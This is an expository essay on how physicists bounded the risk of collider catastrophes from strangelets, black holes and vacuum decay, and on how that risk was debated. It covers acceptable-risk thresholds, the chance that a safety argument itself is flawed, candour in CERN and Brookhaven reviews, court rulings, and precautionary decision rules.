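If strangelets consumed stars much more slowly than expected, the stars would give off some extra light instead of exploding. Kent puts the upper bound on the risk in this case at 2 in a million. The bound would not apply at all to a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Such a strangelet would have time to start growing at RHIC but would decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario contrived, though less so than the assumptions that make the Moon irrelevant as evidence. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, none of which affected the theoretical case against strangelets.

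LA-602's policy of exaggerating every doubtful point fails for strangelets, because enough pessimistic assumptions remove the bound. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this and said their case for safety rested on theory, with the astronomical bounds as additional support. They added that an assumption that removes a bound does not make a disaster more likely.

The risk from the LHC was harder to bound because its lead collisions would have about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays become much rarer as energy rises. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, leaving an upper bound on the risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 for ten years of running. They advised improving the argument before the LHC started.

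By 2008 physicists had measurements from RHIC itself. Ellis and colleagues reported that particles came out of its collisions in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to survive. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot, and the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet would be more thinly spread, so Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC was less likely to make strangelets than RHIC. This is good evidence, but physicists could collect it only by running the machine people had worried about.

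### Black holes and dense stars

Assuming that space has three dimensions, Jaffe and colleagues had called an accelerator capable of making black holes a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two pairs of physicists calculated that the LHC might make black holes, perhaps as often as one a second, if there were extra dimensions of the right size. Johnson reports that CERN's new safety study, published in 2003, accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if these theories were right, but argued that the black holes would evaporate too quickly to do harm.

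In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate by giving off radiation, and that the smallest ones lose mass fastest. Nearly all physicists accept the prediction, but nobody has observed the evaporation. William Unruh, who had helped to establish the prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold in 2004 that whether real black holes radiate was still an open question. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

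In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if the LHC made stable black holes and the Earth's gravity trapped some of them. Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 predictions, and Mangano worked at CERN.

The risk from electrically charged black holes was easy to bound. Electrical forces would slow down the ones that cosmic rays make, stopping the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Both bodies would have collected many of them over billions of years, and both are still here. But only gravity would act on a neutral black hole. One made by a cosmic ray would hit roughly one particle as it passed through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate.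 They nevertheless assumed that this could happen, so they could not rely on the survival of the Earth and the Sun to rule out danger from neutral black holes.

They then worked out how fast a trapped black hole could grow, which depends on how far its unusually strong gravity reaches before ordinary, much weaker gravity takes over. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do any damage. With four or more extra dimensions of the simplest kind, for example, growth would take about 100 billion years, though with two it might take only tens of thousands.

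For the dangerous cases, physicists studied white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a volume like the Earth's. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If there were one or two extra dimensions and black holes could grow quickly in the Earth, black holes produced by cosmic rays would destroy white dwarfs within a few thousand years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out stable black holes whose strong gravity reaches further than about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is in no danger from black holes whose strong gravity reaches less than 20 nanometres, so no dangerous case is left.

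Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a further check. Their magnetic fields deflect many cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays that hit the companion would make neutral black holes, and some of these would reach the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Even if the black holes were the heaviest the LHC could make and protons made up only a tenth of cosmic rays, the neutron star in a typical billion-year-old pair would have received about ten, and one would be enough to destroy it. This check is weaker than the one from white dwarfs, because it fails if nearly all the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei and the neutrinos that physicists expect alongside them are missing or interact unusually weakly.

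Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Their argument is conservative in the same way as the one in LA-602. They concluded that there was no significant risk, but they did not estimate its probability. Ellis and colleagues, including Mangano, made the argument a central part of CERN's 2008 report.

A more powerful collider would need a new calculation, because it could make heavier black holes and because fewer cosmic rays match its energy. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this calculation for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

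### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

The survival bound rests on the idea that a long run without disaster would be surprising if disasters were common. This reasoning works for a car or a white dwarf, but not in the same way for the Earth, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Similarly, a survey of only the climbers who returned from a mountain would record no deaths, however dangerous the climb.

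Tegmark and Bostrom argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that many earlier bounds had given a false sense of security because of an observation selection effect. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived so far, whatever the true rate of catastrophes. Even a rate of one every 10,000 years would be compatible with everything we remember, provided we had been extraordinarily lucky.

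One way around the problem is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. Other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and there are stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument also qualify, since people could have evolved in a galaxy without old white dwarfs and noticed their absence.

Vacuum decay is different because the bubble expands at the speed of light. Nobody can see it destroy something else first, because the light from that event would arrive with the bubble. The selection effect therefore undermines the smallest number in the debate, the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that follows from Hut and Rees's count.

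Tegmark and Bostrom's solution was to use the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes destroyed regions of space frequently, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* and multiplied it by e^(−*t*/*τ*), the chance that a region survives that long if catastrophes come on average once every *τ* years. From this they calculated the chance that an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If *τ* were less than 1.1 billion years, that chance would be less than one in a thousand. So they were 99.9% confident that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

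To apply this to colliders, they used a very cautious reading of the Brookhaven report, in which nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. That limits the risk to at most 10⁻¹² a year, or 1 in 100 billion over ten years. This ceiling is more than a trillion trillion times higher than the one from Hut and Rees's count, but it does not rely on our own survival as evidence.

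In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the reasoning works only for catastrophes that prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones. Most of the proposed disasters would not do this. A strangelet, for example, could consume a planet without stopping a new one from forming elsewhere billions of years later. The objection applies much less to vacuum decay, which would leave nothing for later planets to form from and was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. They also warned that their bound does not cover dangers that only technology can create, such as engineered microbes, because it relies on what has happened in nature.

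### What the authorities required

Physicists published many upper bounds on the probability of disaster, but no authority appears to have set a maximum that either collider had to stay below. Kent, who looked for accepted standards, wrote that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. In practice, the decision depended on the personal standards of the scientists the laboratories chose to consult.

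The laboratories commissioned the official reviews themselves. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked for the RHIC report in July 1999 and received it that September, while the machine was being prepared for use. His instructions were to collect the safety arguments on each scenario in a single report, and did not mention a limit on the risk. In the published version, Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its consequences, but said they saw no reason to delay. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report.

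CERN decided to build the LHC in 1991. Its director-general asked for the first LHC safety study before June 2002, and the panel published it in 2003. Ellis and colleagues describe the panel as independent, though Johnson notes that one of its six members worked at CERN. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review as the machine neared completion, and four of its five authors came from CERN's theory division. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that John Ellis later told *Physics World* that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". His view may reflect justified confidence in the physics, but it suggests that at least one reviewer did not see the reviews as a test the LHC could fail.

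The courts did not impose a limit either. Opponents of the LHC sued in Hawaii, and in 2008 a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in Switzerland and France. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

The collider reviews are therefore an imperfect precedent for the missing-bound argument. The laboratories accepted that they should explain why their machines were safe, and physicists invented new ways of doing so. But nobody had the power to stop a collider if a bound was too high or depended on the wrong assumptions. If a regulator had required a bound based on astronomical evidence that held even under the most pessimistic assumptions about strangelets, physicists could not have supplied one in 1999, and RHIC would have had to wait.

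## How small must a bound be, and can it be trusted? 2000–2017

When RHIC started in 2000, physicists had published upper bounds on the risk of a strangelet disaster ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. No authority had said how small a bound had to be. Kent tried to work out a limit, and other critics later asked whether anyone should believe such small numbers.

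### How many deaths a bound allows

Kent started with the main bound from Dar and colleagues, a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster over ten years of running RHIC. For one person that is a trivial risk, about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a strangelet disaster would have killed all 6 billion people then alive, so the expected number of deaths at the bound is

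2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

By his test, the bound is reassuring on its own only if people would still run RHIC knowing that the risk was that high. He thought they would refuse, because no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. He also argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the expected number of people. This argument assumes that people are risk-averse, as they are when they buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The weakest of the lunar bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

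Kent guessed that most people would accept at most ten or so certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. This values the experiment at ten lives, so the threshold *c*/*L* is 10 in 6 billion, or 1 in 600 million. The bound from Dar and colleagues is too high by a factor of 12.

One of its authors, Álvaro de Rújula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Anyone who rejects that calculation needs another way to compare a tiny chance of killing everyone with the ordinary dangers that safety rules cover.

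In the original version of their RHIC review, Jaffe, Busza and their colleagues wrote that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 10,000 means an expected toll of 600,000 deaths. After Kent criticised the reassuring wording, they removed it and tightened the bounds by a factor of ten. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the revised report. In April 2003 its website still linked to the original.

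In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed how the mistake had happened. The reviewers had calculated that if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made 10,000 or more of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be about e^(−10,000), effectively zero, so its survival rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

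Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound of 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of disasters over those 50 million decades would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

### Limits of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²² a year

For a stricter standard, Kent turned to Britain's rules for burying nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Kent took a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people. Since a global catastrophe would kill roughly a billion times as many, he argued that a consistent policy would require a risk about a billion times lower:

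10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This ignores everyone who would have lived later. The Board's guidelines gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now, and Kent agreed with them. He supposed that the Earth could support about 10¹⁰ people, each living 100 years, for another billion years. The number of future lives at stake is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷,

or ten million times the number of people alive today. Dividing the previous limit by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year. Kent called this calculation crude and conceded that it was controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

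Hardly any of the collider bounds meet these limits. The main bound from Dar and colleagues is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. Tegmark and Bostrom's later figure of 10⁻¹² a year is a thousand times too high. Hut and Rees's count of cosmic-ray collisions meets both limits, but only for vacuum decay, and only if our own survival counts as evidence.

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about six millionths of an expected death a year, which is far stricter than Kent's guess that people might accept up to ten deaths for RHIC. Most of the difference comes from his choice of nuclear waste as the comparison. A regulator who started with an activity in which society tolerates more deaths would set a looser limit. The argument about 120 deaths is more persuasive because it assumes only that people would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for a physics experiment.

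Kent also replied to several objections. One was that his limits left out the benefits of research. He answered that the argument about 120 deaths already allows for them, since people would refuse that trade despite knowing what RHIC was for. He was less sure about the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves or enables a huge number of lives, and the chance of that need not be small by comparison. But he added that a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible.

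Others told him that such limits were utopian and would stop science, and perhaps ordinary life. Kent thought this premature. Regulators already used limits of one in a million for accidents that would kill a few people, and nobody had seriously tried to find out how far physicists could lower the bounds for RHIC. More theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered them greatly. He accepted that this might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that a policy nobody could apply consistently would need rethinking.

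Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which would permit any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Many thoughtful people found this reasonable, but Kent did not see why a natural risk should excuse an artificial one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Even if the test is accepted, the main bound from Dar and colleagues is about twice as high as it allows.

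Kent judged only the bounds derived from astronomy. He left open whether the theoretical case against strangelets was sufficient by itself, as Jaffe and colleagues maintained in their revised report. He advised agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A physicist who calculates the probability of a disaster assumes that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens to a very small probability without that assumption. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound, and ¬*A* the statement that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

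P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, and you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, you think a catastrophe unlikely, and put that at 1 in 1,000 too. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

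A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who know that lives depend on their arithmetic, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists make serious mistakes as well. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. The strangelet bound from Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps to derive, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall.

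Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published the problem of observation selection. The flaw was real, but it mattered most for vacuum decay, and the corrected bound was still very low. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the result depends heavily on P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is also the hardest term to estimate. Someone who discovers that a safety argument is flawed is left with the estimate they had before reading it. If they already found a collider disaster far-fetched, they might put P(*X*|¬*A*) at far less than 1 in 1,000.

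Someone with no idea of the value can only say that it is at most 1, so the formula gives a ceiling a little above P(¬*A*), the chance that the argument is flawed. Johnson reasoned this way in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. He took error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 from studies of published papers and concluded that the ceiling on the LHC's risk consisted mostly of the chance that its safety assessment was wrong. As Johnson says, an error in the assessment would not mean that the LHC was dangerous. But a ceiling of 1% is far too high for any experiment to pass Kent's test.

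Ord and colleagues applied the formula to CERN's 2008 safety report. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered generous, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. With a limit of ten expected deaths, that chance would have to be below 0.0015%. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, but could find no plausible combination that made the LHC acceptable without further argument. They wanted more work, by people from several disciplines, before CERN relied on the report.

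The same correction lowers probabilities that are close to 100%. If an argument implies that a disaster is 99.9% likely but has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and you would think the disaster 20% likely without it, the overall probability is about 92%. Doubt about an argument moves the probability towards what you would believe without it. This applies to confident forecasts of disaster, including disaster from AI, as much as to assurances of safety.

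### Whether any paper could satisfy a doubter

At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker used this reasoning, with the same two figures of 1 in 1,000, to argue against switching on the LHC. Yudkowsky responded in his essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He accepted the verbal argument that the safety papers might contain an error or the theory might be wrong, and that in either case there was some chance of disaster. He objected to the numbers, which he said the speaker had "pulled out of thin air", because they made a vague feeling of doubt seem more authoritative than it was.

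He also thought the numbers gave the false impression that another paper could settle the matter. If "maybe the analysis is wrong" is a reason not to switch on the LHC today, it will still be one after physicists publish a better analysis. Yudkowsky was 75% confident that the speaker would have given the same figures whatever physicists had written. He proposed instead debating a general rule that society should ban physics experiments whenever it cannot be absolutely certain of the arguments for their safety. People who consider the rule are more likely to think of what else it would stop.

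Yudkowsky admitted that his own attitudes were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once.

Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove the doubt completely, but reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it, because the assurance fails only if both are flawed. The table shows how quickly the doubt could shrink as arguments are added, assuming that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that disaster follows in 1 in 1,000 of the cases where all of them are flawed.

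| Independent arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Remaining risk | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 6 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 0.006 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000006 |

On these figures, two arguments would be enough for someone who tolerates ten expected deaths, and four for someone who sets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. No number would be enough for someone who insists on zero. So Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against a doubter who never names a limit, but is much weaker against one who does.

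The table assumes that the arguments are independent, which real arguments seldom are. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's case on black holes for its layers of argument, each needed only if the one before it fails. But the same two physicists wrote every layer, and an error in the basic theory could affect more than one. Kent had noted a similar problem at RHIC, where the astronomical bounds relied on theoretical assumptions and could fail along with the theory. Several checks can also miss the same mistake, as happened during the LHC's construction. In 2007 one of its magnet units failed in a test because the engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, four engineering reviews had also missed the error.

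Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that the argument might seem to prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so keeping hold of it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel. This reply requires the doubter to describe how the disaster could happen. LHC critics could do so, since published theories allowed the machine to make black holes. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example rises to about one in ten million.

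### Candour and public relations

Whether a safety argument is sound also depends on how hard the people making it looked for flaws. In June 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky compared the RHIC review with LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. He described LA-602 as the work of people curious about the answer, and the RHIC review as "a work of public relations". LA-602 was a secret paper for other scientists. It marked where the argument relied on extrapolation and ended by admitting that the air might burn in some way its writers had not considered. The RHIC review opens with a six-page summary for non-specialists, leaves the physics to appendices, and declares the disaster scenarios "firmly excluded".

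Yudkowsky's main evidence was an interview that Robert Jaffe, the review's lead author, gave to an MIT student in 2002. Jaffe said that no scientist who understood the physics had ever thought RHIC posed the slightest threat, and that the review was an attempt to take the public's fears seriously. Yudkowsky was not afraid of colliders either, but he worried that scientists would get into the habit of treating the end of the world as a public relations problem, and would do the same when a danger was real.

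Yudkowsky blamed society more than the physicists. Since the 1940s, he argued, society had adopted a "Gotcha!" attitude, under which any scientist who admits to a trace of uncertain danger puts a whole field's funding at risk. He concluded that an honest assessment would now have to be kept secret and published fifty years later. Readers replied that a secret report cannot help the public decide which risks to accept, and he agreed that he had no solution.

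The contrast is less sharp than he made it. LA-602 also has a categorical abstract, and it was easier to be candid in a report written after the first atomic explosions than in the RHIC review, which concerned a collider that had not yet started.

CERN's later conduct supports Yudkowsky's complaint better than the RHIC review does. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. When John Ellis presented the 2008 safety report to his colleagues, one of them observed that he had "very wisely" avoided the word "probability". "Absolutely," Ellis replied. He added that the astronomer Martin Rees had once put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, but that Rees had since given him a statement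 denying that he had ever made an estimate or believed there was any risk.

The wording also grew stronger from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, citing their work, wrote that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the safety group's report "proof".

Physicists did have a reason to avoid giving numbers, because people mistake ceilings on a risk for estimates of it. Even Ord did so in an earlier post on the Practical Ethics blog, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, where he gave 1 in 50 million as the official chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth by making a strangelet. The figure matches the ceiling that Dar and colleagues had calculated for RHIC. But if a laboratory publishes no ceiling, outsiders have nothing to compare with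 a limit on acceptable risk.

### The burden of proof in court

Opponents of the LHC asked courts in several countries to stop it, and most of the cases ended before any judge considered the physics. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed one suit because of CERN's immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued under an American law that requires environmental impact statements for major federal projects. A win would only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement. The judge who dismissed their case in 2008 acknowledged that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the case failed again two years later, this time also because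 the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm".

American judges rarely forbid an activity merely because it might hurt someone, though Johnson found that they can. A railway company in Kentucky sued to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars that held up the ground near its tracks. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to stop the mine, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it happened at exactly the wrong moment. In 1946 an appeal court reversed his decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, but the trial judge had already found that the ground would probably slip. In 1892, a New York court let a builder go on blasting rock next to a neighbour's damaged property, reasoning that to treat blasting as unlawful in itself would end all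 public improvements in the city.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) dealt with the missing-bound argument directly. A German woman living in Zurich feared that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to limit the LHC to energies older colliders had already reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger empirically.

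The judges accepted much of her principle. The German constitution obliges the state to protect life, and they held that the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause apocalyptic harm, that harm must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. If experts seriously discuss a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is helping to create the risk.

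But the court refused to hear her complaint because she had not shown that a danger existed. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), it found that she could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared would happen. The court reasoned that the state has no duty to refute every warning, because such a duty would leave officials unable to tell serious warnings from idle prophecies and would make large experiments in basic physics impossible. It treated doubts beyond what science can currently test as a residual risk that everyone in a technological society has to bear. On the evidence before the court, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most experts considered the models refuted.

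The ruling divides the burden of proof. Whoever raises the alarm must first describe a coherent route to disaster, much as Ord and colleagues require in their answer about the pencil. The state must then be able to show that the disaster is practically excluded. The court did not quantify "practically excluded" and left the weighing of the scientific evidence to the government. In a later ruling, a court in North Rhine-Westphalia found a hazard impossible in view of CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

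Johnson thought judges should not defer so readily. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he observes that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and that many of the rest are their friends and colleagues, so a court would struggle to find a disinterested expert. A full assessment may also require facts that the experiment is meant to discover, such as whether space has extra dimensions. And if the calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger.

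Johnson therefore suggested that judges examine the people and the process behind a safety argument. They could ask whether the careers of those making the argument depended on the outcome, how many steps it has, and how many of those steps require personal judgement. Bias can enter at many points in a long chain of assumptions, whereas it won't make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Judges could also compare what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who was confident that the LHC was safe but warned that financial experts had conflicts of interest and had ignored unlikely disasters.

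By these standards, CERN's assurances deserve less weight than the laboratory gave them. But a biased author can still be right, and examining motives does not set an upper bound on the risk. A judge who followed Johnson's advice might distrust the safety report, have no better estimate, and still have to decide which side should win.

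## Which precautionary rules act on a missing bound, 1974 to the present

A judge in that position needs a rule for cases where nobody has established how large a risk is. Lawyers, philosophers and environmentalists have proposed many such rules, all called the precautionary principle. All of them allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm, but they disagree about whether a missing bound on the risk is enough reason to restrict an activity.

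### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes rules like this partly to a history of regulators waiting too long for proof, as they did with asbestos and lung disease.

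Under Principle 15, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing, but a government does not have to restrict an activity just because a bound is missing. The principle applies only when there is already a threat and the measure is worth its cost. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions still comply with Principle 15 if they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their reason.

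Some critics therefore call Principle 15 trivial. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, because the principle limits the methods a government may use to make decisions. A regulator who compares the cost of stopping, *c*, with the expected loss, *pL*, cannot finish the calculation without a value for *p*. Principle 15 at least prevents the regulator from treating the missing value as zero.

A 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, produced a stronger version. Their statement, which the organiser, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), still publishes, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and says that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. A missing bound is therefore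 enough to justify some precaution, because a proponent who cannot supply a safety argument has not met that burden.

The statement leaves unclear how much precaution it requires. Turner and Hartzell note that a precautionary measure could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage or preparing to repair it afterwards. The statement also sets no standard of proof. Its defenders usually want an activity's proponents to show that it is safe to some agreed standard, not with absolute certainty. They also argue that putting the burden on proponents gives them a reason to investigate, since a company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has an incentive not to look for harm.

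### Choosing by the worst case

Under maximin, a rule from decision theory, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If stopping an activity removes the whole risk, the worst outcome is a loss of *c* after stopping and a loss of *L* after going ahead. Stopping is therefore the maximin choice whenever *c* is smaller than *L*. This choice does not depend on the probability of catastrophe, so a bound of one in a trillion on that probability would not change it.

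This is too cautious for general use. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, even if the chance of getting 5 is only 1%. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed restricting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
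- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. A missing bound helps to meet the first condition but not the others. The second condition is, in effect, that stopping would sacrifice little that anyone values, so on this rule a missing bound justifies restriction only when that is true. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition more broadly, so that it also covers outcomes too bad for any gain to outweigh. On that reading, the rule could justify restrictions that sacrifice a great deal.

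Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so these cases give no guidance for harder ones. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson, in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), recommends maximin for AI without Gardiner's requirement that the forgone gains matter little.

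Maximin also has odd results when stopping might not work. If the catastrophe could happen anyway, the worst outcome of stopping is a loss of *c* + *L*, which is worse than *L*, so the maximin choice is to go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrated this in 1997 with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would harm animals that drink the water either way. If the lake's death is a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals a loss of 5, the worst outcome is 17 with treatment and 12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing.

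Under a rival rule, minimax regret, the lake should be treated. Regret is the difference between what you get and the best you could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Treating the lake needlessly causes a regret of 5. Letting it die when treatment would have saved it causes a regret of 7, the difference between losing 12 and losing 5. In general, stopping needlessly causes a regret of *c*, and going ahead when stopping would have prevented a catastrophe causes a regret of *L* − *c*. The rule therefore favours stopping whenever *c* is less than half of *L*, even if stopping might fail. As with maximin, the result does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

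The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes special precautions against worst cases whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible, partly because people underestimate the expected cost of very large losses. But he warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. For irreversible harms whose size and likelihood regulators do not know, he recommends buying an option, which means paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Under this approach, a missing bound justifies paying for the option but not necessarily a ban.

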